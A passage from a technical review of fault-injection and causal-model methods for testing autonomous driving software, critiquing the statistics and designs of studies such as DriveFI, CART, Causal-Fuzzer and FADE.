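| Selection and confirming runs | 58 | 763 times as long |
| Selection, confirming runs and training | 181 to 366 | 121 to 245 times as long |

The saving is large by any of these counts. The last row is probably the fairest count for a team starting from nothing, and the middle row is probably the fairest for a team that already has a trained model.

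Two other figures in the paper are inconsistent. The main text gives 272 days for the exhaustive search, but the footnote to the same sentence gives 615 and shows the multiplication, which is correct. The summary table lists hazard rates of 0.36 and 0.20 for the two scenarios with critical faults, which cannot average 82% whether they are fractions or percentages. This looks like a copying error, because the neighbouring column, for the percentage of faults that were critical, contains the same two numbers in the opposite order. The 82% agrees with the counts of 460 and 561.

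### Would random injection have found the same faults?

DriveFI found 460 hazards and several weeks of random injection found none, but the two campaigns used very different faults. The 2,400 hardware injections were run on motorways in DriveAV. They could not be run in Apollo because it and the injection tool needed different versions of Nvidia's driver software. DriveFI selected only errors in module outputs, which were tested in Apollo on city streets.

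One of the random campaigns on module outputs drew its corrupted values from the variable's whole range, so many were milder than the extremes on DriveFI's list. Another injected the 41 listed fault types at random moments, which makes it a much fairer comparison. It also produced no hazard, but Jha and colleagues do not report how many runs it contained.

Their other figures allow an estimate of what it should have found. The list holds 98,400 faults for each scenario, or 295,200 for the three. At least 460 of these are dangerous, which is 0.156%. The chance of hitting at least one in n uniform draws is

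1 − (1 − 0.00156)ⁿ

and it reaches 95% at about 1,900 draws. At nine minutes each, that is 12 days of simulation. If the campaign consisted of the same 20 to 50 runs for each type as the training data, it had between 820 and 2,050 runs. Even with all of them on the three Apollo scenarios, the chance of seeing no hazard would lie between 28% at the low end and 4% at the high end. A result of zero is therefore not very surprising, and it does not show that random testing is hopeless.

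Random testing does appear to be slow. Of the faults DriveFI picked, 82% were dangerous, compared with 0.156% of the full list, a ratio of about 500. This ratio is a better argument for the method than the comparison with zero, but it may still overstate DriveFI's advantage, because the 0.156% counts only the dangerous faults that DriveFI itself found.

The share of dangerous faults that DriveFI catches is unknown, because the team simulated the faults on the critical list but none of the roughly 294,600 that the model had rejected. The model probably misses some, because it uses a weighted sum, which poorly describes software that makes yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. It also predicts only one step ahead, so a fault that causes harm over the following second may never bring the estimate below zero.

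Estimating how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed would take many simulations. If a tester simulated 1,900 randomly chosen rejected faults and saw no hazard, the 95% confidence limit would still allow about 465 dangerous ones among the rest, as many as DriveFI found. Showing that it had missed fewer than a tenth of that number would take about 19,000 runs without a hazard, or 120 days. It would be more efficient to concentrate on rejected faults whose predicted potential was only just above zero, because a small error in the model could have caused them to be wrongly rejected.

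It is also unclear how often a real hardware fault would produce one of the selected errors, such as a moment of full throttle in front of a pedestrian. About 46 of the 2,400 bit flips reached the actuators, and all of those were harmless. To find out, Jha and colleagues propose injecting random hardware faults only in the critical frames. This would reduce the number of frames to test from 7,200 to 68, but they report no such runs.

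### Choosing faults without a causal model

The 2019 experiments lack a comparison between DriveFI and a simple rule, such as "press the throttle when the safety potential is low". Many of DriveFI's choices seem like ones an engineer could have specified in advance, such as accelerating when the car should brake, deleting the pedestrian, or removing the lane on a bend. If a simple rule found most of the same hazards, the Bayesian network would add little.

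Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) had used rules a year earlier in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*. They started from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis in which engineers list a controller's possible commands and the situations in which each would be unsafe. For example, speeding up is unsafe when the vehicle ahead is close. They then used those situations to trigger the injection of faults into data from the radar and the car's own sensors.

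Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of analysis to decide when to inject a fault. One of their rules triggers an acceleration fault when the car is less than about 2.5 seconds behind a slower vehicle. To choose the fault, they score each weight in the network by (g·w)², where w is the weight and g measures how strongly the error in the predicted path responds to changes in w. They take the 100 highest-scoring weights, try flipping individual bits in them, and keep the flip that moves the predicted path furthest in the dangerous direction. The method needs the network and recorded driving data, but no causal graph.

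The experiment by Zhao and colleagues separates the choice of fault from the choice of moment, unlike DriveFI's. In this system, better timing was useful only for faults that could do harm. For faults from the full search, it raised the share of runs that came too close to the vehicle ahead from 31% to 42%. The share did not change for randomly chosen bits, and it fell from 3% to 1.5% for random flips among the 20 highest-scoring weights. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that timing helped with every method.

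They report 29.56 times more hazards than the strongest baseline. However, all the baselines flipped only the sign bit of a weight, while the search could also flip exponent bits, which can change a weight by many orders of magnitude. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the kind of bit flipped rather than from the search. Testing a baseline that flips random exponent bits in the same 100 weights would show how much.

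Hand-written rules are still in use. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026) corrupts the high-level instructions that tell a simulated car where to go, so that the car skips a checkpoint or enters a restricted area. The paper describes faults timed for places where a wrong instruction is hardest to undo, such as the approach to a checkpoint or the edge of a restricted zone.

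A tester can also let a program learn from its own injections. *DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) does this with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator proposes faults, and the discriminator learns to predict whether a fault is critical. The generator improves by producing faults that the discriminator predicts are critical.

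They tested it on a model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Each fault added an offset to the acceleration signal and was defined by three numbers between zero and seven: the offset's size, start time and duration. A fault was critical if the gap between the cars fell below four metres. In each of 100 rounds, the generator produced 128 faults, the simulator ran them all, and 32 were added to the training data. The "passive" mode selected those 32 at random, while the "active" mode selected the faults for which the discriminator's output was least certain and which differed most from earlier ones.

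Of the 12,800 faults in each campaign, 10% were critical with random sampling, 81% in the passive mode and 89% in the active mode. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues call this share "fault coverage", a term that elsewhere in safety engineering usually means the share of faults that a system detects or handles. The active mode's advantage was largest at the start. After ten rounds, 30% of its faults had been critical, while the passive mode had found no critical faults and was doing worse than random sampling.

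From round 60 onwards, every fault in both modes was critical. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because large, long offsets are usually dangerous. When Sedaghatbaf and colleagues injected 100 faults with at least two of the three numbers above seven, 87 were critical. A generator that had learned to produce near-copies of one large offset would also reach 100%, and they do not report how varied their generator's faults were. The same caution applies to DriveFI, because its 561 faults fall in 68 frames, about eight to a frame. Testers who want to repair a system need to know how many different weaknesses they have found, which a count of critical faults does not measure.

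Learning by trial also requires fast trials. A run of the cruise control model takes about 2.4 seconds. At DriveFI's nine minutes a run, 12,800 trials would take 80 days, and the first ten rounds would take eight days. Eight days is within the range of DriveFI's own training time, so the causal model does not save much time at this stage. Once trained, however, it can screen every frame of a new golden run without further simulation, while DELFASE's three numbers apply to faults in one fixed scenario. This advantage assumes that the causal model's weights remain accurate in scenarios unlike the training runs, which Jha and colleagues did not test separately.

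Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, is another option. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind beat random sampling, but that its developers had difficulty defining a suitable reward. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a similar program for car chips, which would pick each fault based on what the previous ones revealed. Its reward would be the gain in diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous hardware faults that the chip's safety mechanisms detect) divided by the resources the injection uses. The proposal has no results yet, and its goal differs from DriveFI's, because a fault can add to a chip's measured coverage without endangering anyone on the road.

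### Work since 2019

Members of the same group soon used the safety potential without the Bayesian network. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) left Apollo's software intact and changed the behaviour of the vehicles around the car it drove. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates, recombines them and alters them at random. Each candidate was a sequence of speed and lane changes by the other vehicles, and candidates that pushed the safety potential lower in simulation were more likely to be kept. When this search found a near miss, a second search explored small variations on it.

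The method found 13 scenarios that ended in a crash. Random changes found one in the same search time, and adaptive stress testing, an existing technique based on machine learning, found five. Li and colleagues also sorted the crashes by underlying cause, which answers the objection about counting near-copies. The 13 crashes fell into five types. The method found all five within 20 hours, while the existing techniques found at most two in 200 hours.

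The choice of safety measure limits what such a search can find. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a rival tool that reproduced all five crash types and found 34 bugs in total. The tool's developers concluded from AV-FUZZER's design and source code that it would have missed 26 of these bugs, partly because it checks only for collisions between vehicles and not for offences such as running a red light. DriveFI's definition of safety has a similar limit, since Jha and colleagues deliberately left out traffic rules.

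After working on how to find dangerous faults, the group turned to detecting them while a vehicle is driving. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes running redundant copies of the driving software on slightly different sensor data to detect silent hardware errors with fewer resources than full duplication.

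Jha, Miao and colleagues (2021) also developed a different measure of danger. In *Watch out for the risky actors*, they score each road user by the risk it poses to the car, given the car's path and the uncertainty about where the road user will go next. By 2024 the central idea was whether the car has an escape route. A car with a clear road ahead but vehicles on both sides has a high safety potential along the road, but no escape route if something unexpected happens. In the slides for *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2024) object that measures based on collision paths often warn too late to avoid an accident.

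In a test of the new measure, a safety program took over from the driving software when the risk rose. In 1,000 simulated scenarios in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, one learned driving agent crashed 118 times without the program and 15 times with it. A second agent's crashes fell from 440 to 129. The experiment tested accident prevention and involved no fault injection. The slides end with a plan to combine the two lines of work by using the risk measure to select the scenes and road users to target, and DriveFI to select the faults to inject there.

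## Where does the causal graph come from, and what if it is wrong?

Jha and colleagues took DriveFI's graph from the design of the driving software. This is the most direct source, because the code determines which module reads which messages. If the planner never receives the raw camera image, the graph needs no arrow from the image to the planner. But a software diagram shows only the connections that somebody designed, so it leaves out a shared power supply, an overheating processor that slows two modules at once, and the effect of steering on the next camera image. It also shows little of what happens inside a learned component. If a single network turns the whole image into a steering angle, the diagram has one arrow from the image to the angle, although the network may ignore most of the image.

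Expert knowledge fills some of these gaps. Engineers know that rain affects both the camera and tyre grip, and that a crash at the end of a run cannot have caused a setting chosen at the start. But they mostly list interactions they have already thought of, and fault injection is supposed to find the others.

The third source is causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers the graph from records of many runs. It can find connections that nobody drew, but it needs a lot of varied data and relies on assumptions that may be false. Researchers often combine it with expert knowledge.

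### From test runs to a graph

Many discovery algorithms work by testing which variables are statistically independent. Take an invented robot that runs 400 missions, half with a slow sensor setting and half with a fast one. The log records the setting, whether the robot's estimate of its position had a large error, and whether the mission failed:

| Failed missions | Large position error | Small position error | All missions |
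|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor | 80 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Fast sensor | 20 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 36 of 200 (18%) |

The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then looks for links to remove. Missions with the slow sensor fail more than twice as often, so the setting and the outcome are related. But among missions with a large position error, half fail whichever setting is used, and among those with a small error, 10% fail whichever setting is used. Once the position error is known, the setting gives no further information about the outcome, so the algorithm removes the link between them. It applies the same test to the other two links and keeps both.

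That leaves the undirected graph setting — error — failure. The setting could affect the error, which then affects failure, the chain could run backwards, or the error could cause both of the others. All three graphs would produce the same table, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class. The data rule out a graph in which both arrows point into the error, because that graph would make the setting and failure unrelated across all missions.

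People choose the sensor setting before the mission, so nothing that happens during the mission can cause it. This prior constraint means the first arrow must run from the setting to the error. The two arrows cannot both point into the error, so the second must run from the error to the failure.

Independence tests are less useful in a real example from *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023). In its navigation data, missions with more path-planning failures succeeded more often. But among missions with the same obstacle cost, a score for the obstacles along the route, those with more planning failures succeeded less often. Each pair of these three variables stays related when the third is held fixed, so the algorithm keeps all three links, and independence tests alone cannot determine their directions. Someone has to supply the knowledge that obstacles affect planning and not the reverse.

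### Tracing a robot's failure to its settings

CARE, short for Causal Robotics Debugging, looks for settings that cause failed missions and excessive energy use. (Hossen and colleagues call a failed mission a "functional fault"; this report calls it a failure and the wrong setting the fault.) Its graph has three layers: settings affect intermediate measurements, such as distance travelled, which affect mission success and energy use. The constraints forbid arrows from one setting to another or from an outcome back to a setting.

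The team trained the model on 400 simulated missions of a Husky, a wheeled robot, with randomly chosen settings. The robot had to reach five places without knowing where the obstacles were. The discovery algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, marks links that a hidden common cause might explain. CARE resolves these uncertain links by choosing simple explanations. If a sufficiently simple hidden variable could explain a link, CARE treats that variable as a common cause. Otherwise it picks the link direction that requires less random noise. This gives a complete graph from limited data, but simplicity is weaker evidence than an experiment.

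For each path from a setting to an outcome, CARE then estimates how much each variable changes, on average, when a tester sets the one before it to a different value. It treats the settings on the paths with the largest average effects as suspected causes.

To check the ranking, Hossen and colleagues varied two settings at a time from a high-ranked, a middle-ranked and a low-ranked path, with 50 trials for each. The variance in energy use fell with rank, from 24.3 to 13.8 to 7.3 in simulation and from 64.4 to 26.6 to 12.4 on a physical Husky. For mission success in simulation, the variance was nearly equal for the high-ranked and middle-ranked paths, at 11.8 and 11.2. The team skipped the second-ranked path because its score was too close to its neighbours', so the check shows only that CARE can separate settings with clearly different scores.

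CARE also produced fewer false positives than Cooperative Bug Isolation, which ranks possible causes by their correlation with failures. On a test set of 20 failures with two to four true causes each, CARE wrongly identified 13 settings as causes (less than one per failure), while Cooperative Bug Isolation wrongly identified 116 (about six per failure).

The team then used the model from the simulated Husky to diagnose a physical Turtlebot 3. Accuracy was 8% lower than on the simulated Husky, precision 4% lower and recall 6% lower, and the error shrank as the team added data from the Turtlebot. The two robots share navigation software, so this is good evidence that a model can still work on different hardware, but it doesn't test a change of software.

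CARE's ranking is a general causal claim, because it depends on which objective the robot missed but not on the particular mission. Two missions that missed the same objective would produce the same ranking, even if the top-ranked setting had a harmful value in only one of them.

### Choosing the next driving test

*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero et al., 2024) uses a learned causal graph to decide which simulation to run next. Its method, CART, varies the scenario without altering the software, though a tester could add faults to the list of inputs. The study tested Pylot, a driving system built on pre-trained neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Each test had 16 inputs, such as road type, weather and target speed. Pylot had to meet six requirements: follow the lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, obey traffic rules,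 and arrive in time.

CART learns a graph from earlier tests and keeps the six tests that came closest to violating the requirements. For each test, it picks one input to change, which half the time is the input with the most arrows to the outputs and otherwise is chosen at random. It tries every possible value of that input in the causal model, drawing 1,000 samples for each, and runs only the most promising test in the simulator. It then adds the results to the database and learns the graph again. Choosing a test takes about seven seconds, while running one takes about nine minutes.

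The main rival was SAMOTA, which also predicts test results but uses ordinary machine learning. MOSA and FITEST are evolutionary searches that run every candidate in the simulator. Giamattei and colleagues gave each method 20 sessions of two hours, enough for about a dozen tests per session:

| Method | Earlier tests supplied | Average violations per session |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 13.65 |
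| CART | 39 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 9.45 |
| SAMOTA | None | 9.10 |
| Random testing | None | 5.25 |
| FITEST | None | 4.90 |
| MOSA | None | 4.50 |

CART's lead over every rival was statistically significant when it had 100 earlier tests, but its lead over SAMOTA was not significant when it had only 39 earlier tests. In separate sessions that aimed to violate as many different requirements as possible, CART with 100 earlier tests typically violated three of the six, while every other method typically violated two. No method ever violated the pedestrian requirement.

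Nearly all of the 13.65 violations concerned two requirements, avoiding other vehicles and arriving in time. A car that crashes usually also fails to arrive, so one crash may often have counted as two violations. The tests in these sessions were also less varied than SAMOTA's.

The 100 earlier random tests take about 15 hours to run, and at the rate in the table they would reveal about 39 violations. Over the full 17 hours, CART would find about 53 violations, roughly a fifth more than the 45 or so that random testing would find. A team that already has 100 tests on file gets the much larger gain shown in the table.

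It is unclear how much of CART's gain comes from causality. Giamattei and colleagues give road type as a possible confounder of target speed and distance from the lane centre. But if a tester picks the speed and the road type independently at random, an ordinary regression would also estimate the effect of speed correctly. CART's predictions had an error of about 5%, compared with about 15% for SAMOTA's, but SAMOTA was slightly better at ranking tests by danger. Predictions were also about equally accurate with each of five discovery algorithms. Replacing the graph with an ordinary regression and keeping the same search would show what the graph contributes.

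### A new graph for every scenario

CART learns one graph from many tests, whereas Causal-Fuzzer learns a separate graph from the successive moments of each simulated drive. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present Causal-Fuzzer in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The tool divides the area around the car into 32 cells and records which ones contain a vehicle. It also records whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or holding steady, and whether the car or another vehicle has caused a collision.

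Causal-Fuzzer uses the graph in two ways. It keeps a scenario for further changes if the scenario's graph differs enough from earlier ones, on the theory that a new pattern of arrows means a new kind of situation. It also estimates each vehicle's influence by adding up the strengths of the arrows from the cells the vehicle occupies, and half the time it concentrates its changes on the most influential vehicles. In one example, a vehicle in the next lane scored 0.73 and an oncoming one scored 0.04.

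Tang and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in four types of scenario, with two ten-hour runs of each method per type. Causal-Fuzzer found 98.4 violations on average. DoppelTest, which runs several copies of the driving software on the same road, found 42.4, AV-FUZZER found 36.4 and random testing found 7.5. Causal-Fuzzer's count fell to 52.6 when the team replaced its targeted changes with random ones, and to 71.8 when they removed the feedback from the graphs. Knowing which vehicle to change therefore seems to matter more than looking for new graphs, although two runs per scenario type are too few to be sure.

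The results on variety are less convincing. Tang and colleagues report 134% more variety than "the best-performing baseline", but that figure compares Causal-Fuzzer's 12.9 distinct patterns with DoppelTest's 5.5. AV-FUZZER scored higher than DoppelTest, with 6.8, and the gain over it is about 90%. The measure also counts patterns in the same kind of graph that Causal-Fuzzer uses to guide its search, which gives the tool a built-in advantage.

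The graphs may also be unreliable. LiNGAM, the algorithm used to discover them, models each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, as DriveFI's model does. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, LiNGAM can determine the direction of every arrow, which independence tests often cannot. But this result requires continuous noise, and nearly every variable in these graphs is either zero or one. The tool may still be good at finding crashes, since a rough measure of influence can guide a search even if some arrows are wrong.

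### Changing one road user, or one robot movement

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, also look for the road user who matters most, but without learning a graph from tests. They start from a recorded scene that ended safely and give each road user a danger score. For two vehicles on crossing paths, the score is

relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

with the times in seconds. For one vehicle following another, it is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them. A generative traffic model then steers the highest scorer towards the point of conflict and narrows the gap in arrival times, while everyone else reacts as the model has learned.

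Of the simulations, which lasted eight to ten seconds, 22.7% ended in a collision, compared with 15.3% for the best earlier method on this measure. When Jing and colleagues varied only how they picked the road user, their score gave an 11% collision rate and random choice gave 10%, a difference of about one scene in the hundred they tested. The score improved realism more, keeping the paths about 28% closer to the recorded ones than the next best rule did. However, the score is calculated from geometry and timing, so it doesn't test whether the chosen road user kept the scene safe. That would require changing each of the other road users in turn.

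Interventional causal circuits apply similar reasoning to a robot's planned movements. A causal circuit is a probability model built so that a program can quickly calculate a movement's chance of passing a safety check if it sets one parameter, such as the approach angle, to a new value. When the check rejects a movement, the program can identify the parameter most likely to have caused the rejection and suggest a better value, instead of simply generating another movement at random. It also excludes values outside the range of its data, where a causal estimate would be a guess.

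### What discovery assumes

Most discovery methods assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. If a voltage dip disturbs both the camera and the radar, and nobody records the voltage, an algorithm may wrongly draw an arrow from the camera to the radar. Fast Causal Inference can flag some of these cases, but Hossen and colleagues acknowledge that too many unmeasured causes can still make the graph wrong.

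The standard methods also assume that the causal graph has no loops, and time stamps remove loops only if the log records often enough. If a car makes 30 decisions a second but the log records once a second, the car can steer, measure the result and correct itself many times between two entries. Within one entry, steering is then both a cause and an effect of the car's position.

Another assumption, called faithfulness, is that two variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Fault-tolerant systems are likely to violate it, because engineers design them to cancel the effects of faults. Suppose lost camera frames make a car more likely to miss a pedestrian but also make it slow down just enough to compensate. Lost frames and crashes will then appear unrelated, and the algorithm will remove the link between them. If a later software update stops the car from slowing down, lost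 frames will make crashes more likely, but the graph will not show this.

Finally, the relations must be stable. A graph that combines motorway and city driving may describe an average that fits neither, and weights fitted in dry weather may be wrong in rain.

### How a missing arrow hides a critical fault

The car with 2 metres to spare after a lane change shows why a missing arrow matters. Suppose a fault shifts the car's estimated position 50 metres forward. The planner concludes that the car has already reached a stretch with a higher speed limit and raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. If the graph has no arrow from position to throttle, the causal model keeps the throttle at its value in the golden run:

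| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted throttle | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Predicted speed | 33.8 m/s | 33.5 m/s |
| Predicted safety potential | −0.1 m | 2 m |
| Critical fault? | Yes | No |

Without the arrow, the predicted potential stays at 2 metres whether the position is wrong by 50 metres or five kilometres, so a larger fault would not help. If testers simulate only faults chosen using the model, their simulations will never reveal the mistake.

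An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one. With enough data its estimated weight will be close to zero, and at worst the testers waste some simulations. It therefore makes sense to keep doubtful arrows in safety work. Algorithms based on independence tests instead remove a link unless the data show a clear relation. Suppose a fault raises the crash rate from 5% to 20%, and a team runs 20 tests with it and 20 without. The expected result is four crashes with the fault and one without. An exact statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.34, far above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the algorithm would remove the link even though the fault quadruples the risk.

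### Testing a graph

Every missing arrow is a prediction that testers can check. In the invented robot example, the graph has no arrow from the sensor setting to mission failure, so it predicts that in new missions with the same position error, the failure rate will not depend on the setting. If the rates differ between settings by more than chance would explain, the graph is wrong.

Tang and colleagues are unusual in testing their graphs against data. For 200 scenarios, they report average p-values of 0.001 from two kinds of test and treat both as support for the graphs. The first is a permutation test, which shuffles the variable names on the graph and checks how often a shuffled version fits the data as well as the original, so a low p-value favours the graph. The second is an independence test, where a low p-value ordinarily indicates that two variables are related when the graph implies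 they should not be. If Tang and colleagues report ordinary p-values for this test, the result counts against their graphs.

They also added a randomly generated common cause to the data and, separately, removed part of the data, and the estimated effects barely changed. These checks show that the estimates are stable, but they cannot rule out a real hidden common cause, because the generated variable has no connection to the system. For CART, Giamattei and colleagues found the same graph with 150 earlier tests as with 100 and concluded that it was close to the true one, but a hidden common cause could produce the same wrong graph both times.

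Passive data also cannot distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. A graph that links every pair of variables passes every independence test because it implies no independence.

Fault injection can overcome both limits. A tester can corrupt one variable, record all the others and compare them with the golden runs. If a variable leaves its normal range although the graph has no path to it from the corrupted one, the graph is missing an arrow. With 20 variables and nine minutes a run, one injection into each takes three hours per scenario. The tester cannot tell from the result whether the missing connection is direct. The system may also mask the effect in some scenes, so repeating the injections where the car has little room to spare is worthwhile. This still takes much less time than checking a large sample of the faults that DriveFI rejected, which would take weeks.

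### After a component is retrained

Retraining a network usually changes the function inside the component but leaves the software diagram unchanged, since the same modules still exchange the same messages. A new pedestrian detector may make different mistakes, or use a part of the image that the old one did not use. If the graph has one node for the whole detector, the arrows can stay but the weights need refitting. In a more detailed graph, some arrows may appear or disappear.

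In principle, this repair is easier with a causal model than with an ordinary prediction model, because each variable has its own function. If only the detector has changed, a team can refit the detector's function and keep those for the planner and the brakes. DriveFI's weighted sums weaken this advantage because they only approximate the real functions. If the new detector reports pedestrians earlier, the planner will receive inputs that were rare before, and the old approximation of the planner may no longer fit, even though the planner's code is the same.

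A team can check whether the old causal model still fits by recording new golden runs and injections, then using the model to predict each variable from the recorded values of its direct causes. If the prediction errors for a variable have grown, its function needs refitting or the graph is missing an arrow into it. The team should also rebuild the list of critical faults, because detecting a pedestrian half a second earlier, for example, will change when a fault is dangerous.

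## How do testers know the injected fault made the difference?

Testers check predicted critical faults by injecting them and watching the car. But a crash after an injection does not prove that the injection caused it, because simulated cars also crash with nothing injected. In the junction experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, the published odds correspond to about 112 crashes in the 8,695 runs without injected errors (1.3%) and about 374 in the 9,661 runs with injection switched on (3.9%). At the 1.3% rate, about 124 of the runs with injection switched on would have crashed anyway. Assuming that the errors never prevented a crash, blaming the injection for all 374 crashes would be wrong about a third of the time.

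### Running each scenario twice

Testers can run each scenario once with the fault and once without it, using the same starting conditions and random seed. If only the run with the fault ends in a crash, the fault is the likely cause, but if both runs crash, the comparison gives testers no reason to blame the fault.

Runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers, but their programs can still take different amounts of time to finish their work. A graphics processor can also add up numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a result. In Nascimento and colleagues' set-up, one program simulates the road and exchanges data over a network connection with another that controls the car. A control cycle takes 14.5 milliseconds on average. If one cycle takes longer than usual, a brake command arrives late, and the rest of the run can change.

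Synchronising the programs, as Kayotee does, reduces this variation but also hides delays that a real car would experience. Where some variation remains, testers need repeated runs. It helps to first compare pairs of fault-free runs that use the same seed. If 4% of these pairs end differently, the simulator alone produces that much disagreement, and a fault has to change more than 4% of outcomes before testers should attribute the difference to it.

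### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose a team picks 100 different scenarios and runs each one with and without a camera fault, which makes 100 runs in each arm of the experiment. The results are invented:

| | Crash without the fault | Safe without the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with the fault | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Safe with the fault | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The crash rate rises from 6% to 15%. In 89 pairs both runs ended the same way, so the evidence comes from the other 11. If the fault made no difference, each of those 11 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to one is

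2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.012

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This calculation is known as the exact McNemar test.

If the team ignored the pairing and compared 15 crashes in 100 runs with 6 in another 100, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.063, above the threshold. The crashes are the same, but an unpaired test must account for the chance that one set of runs had harder scenarios, which pairing rules out.

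The estimated effect is nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15. The result applies to the kind of scenario the team sampled. A hundred repeats of one scenario would measure the fault's effect in that scenario only. In the one pair where the car crashed only without the fault, the difference may be due to chance, or the fault may have made the car slow down in time.

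Testing many faults can also make harmless ones appear to have an effect. Among 40 harmless faults, up to two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A result from Nascimento and colleagues may be an example. When they deleted the third crossing vehicle from the car's view, or added a phantom in its place, the odds of a crash fell to about a quarter of the baseline, with a p-value of 0.014. They compared 17 settings with the baseline, and if none had any effect, the chance of at least one result that extreme would still be roughly one in five.

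### When the arms differ in more than the fault

Nascimento and colleagues relied on large numbers of unpaired runs. They left the simulated sensor noise on in both arms, so the baseline car's perception was also imperfect. However, their results suggest that something besides the injected errors differed between the arms.

In about half of the runs with injection switched on, the software decided once, at the start, whether to introduce an error for the whole run. The probability of an error was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, with about the same number of runs for each, so only about 18% of these runs should have contained one. The closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 1.73 metres less in these runs. Even if every run with an error had a closest distance of zero, the average could have fallen by only about 1.6 metres (0.18 × 8.62).

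The results for each probability, which also include runs where errors came and went, point the same way:

| Probability of injection | Odds of a crash compared with baseline | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 times | 1.62 m |
| 5% | 1.00 times | 1.57 m |
| 10% | 2.36 times | 1.55 m |
| 25% | 3.47 times | 1.52 m |
| 50% | 8.53 times | 1.77 m |

The odds of a crash rise with the probability of an error, as expected if the errors cause crashes. The safety margin hardly varies with that probability, and is 1.62 metres smaller with injection even when errors are rare. The injection software may have slowed the control cycle, or the team may have recorded the two arms under different conditions. A third arm, with the injection software running but the probability set to zero, would separate the effect of the software from that of the errors. The rise in crashes looks sound,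 but the finding that misjudged distances reduce the safety margin is doubtful until someone runs that third arm.

The crash figures probably understate the danger of an error, because so many of the runs had no error. If those runs crashed at the baseline rate, about 20% of the runs with a lasting error ended in a crash, compared with about 5% of the whole group. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies count how often the injection actually happened.

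### FADE: discarding violations that happen anyway

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes FADE, a tool that makes the paired comparison part of its search for dangerous faults. It tests cars that combine camera and lidar data. Earlier studies of camera faults had not tested such cars, and Tian and colleagues also object that those studies never checked whether the violations they found would have occurred without the fault.

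FADE injects 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault. The team identified these faults with FMEA and divided them into damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or ageing laser, and interference from outside, such as mud or another car's lidar. FADE also injects a few pairs of faults that share a cause, such as strong light that dazzles both sensors.

Each type has a mathematical model with adjustable settings. For raindrops on the lens, the model draws tilted streaks across the image and replaces each pixel inside a streak with a mixture:

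new pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × random noise

The settings control the number, length and angle of the streaks and their transparency, t.

FADE first runs a scenario without a fault and discards it if the car breaks any safety rule. It then injects several versions of a fault into the same scenario and uses a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that AV-FUZZER uses, to look for more harmful versions. The search stops when the best four versions stay the same for three rounds. FADE scores each version on how much closer in time the car came to a collision than in the fault-free run, and on how far its path departed from the fault-free path. A harmless detour can also raise the second score.

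The team tested Apollo in 100 simulated scenarios for each fault type and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The counts below appear to be scenarios out of 100, since none of the published counts exceeds 99:

| Fault | Average violations, camera | Average violations, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

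Even the least harmful lidar fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused more violations on average (51) than the most harmful camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes distances from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. The lidar can therefore compensate for a tilted camera, but the camera cannot correct wrong distances. Some camera faults were dangerous only in particular situations. For example, a colour shift towards red made Apollo mistake a green light for a red one, so the car stopped and blocked the junction.

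The search looks for the most harmful settings, so a scenario counts even if most tilts would do no damage there. These counts therefore do not mean that a tilted lidar leads to a crash 95% of the time. Violations also include obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination that the fault-free car reached. Under the last rule, a car that detects a broken sensor and pulls over safely has committed a violation. Tian and colleagues do not break the counts down by type of violation.

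The discard rule also depends on how repeatable the simulator is. Suppose a scenario ends in a violation 5% of the time whatever the tester injects. It will usually pass the single fault-free run. If the search then tries 40 versions of a harmless fault, the chance that at least one run ends in a violation is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. FADE reduces this risk by attributing violations in a scenario to a fault only when more than five versions of the fault lead to violations. In this example, that would reduce the chance of wrongly attributing violations to the harmless fault to about 1.4%.

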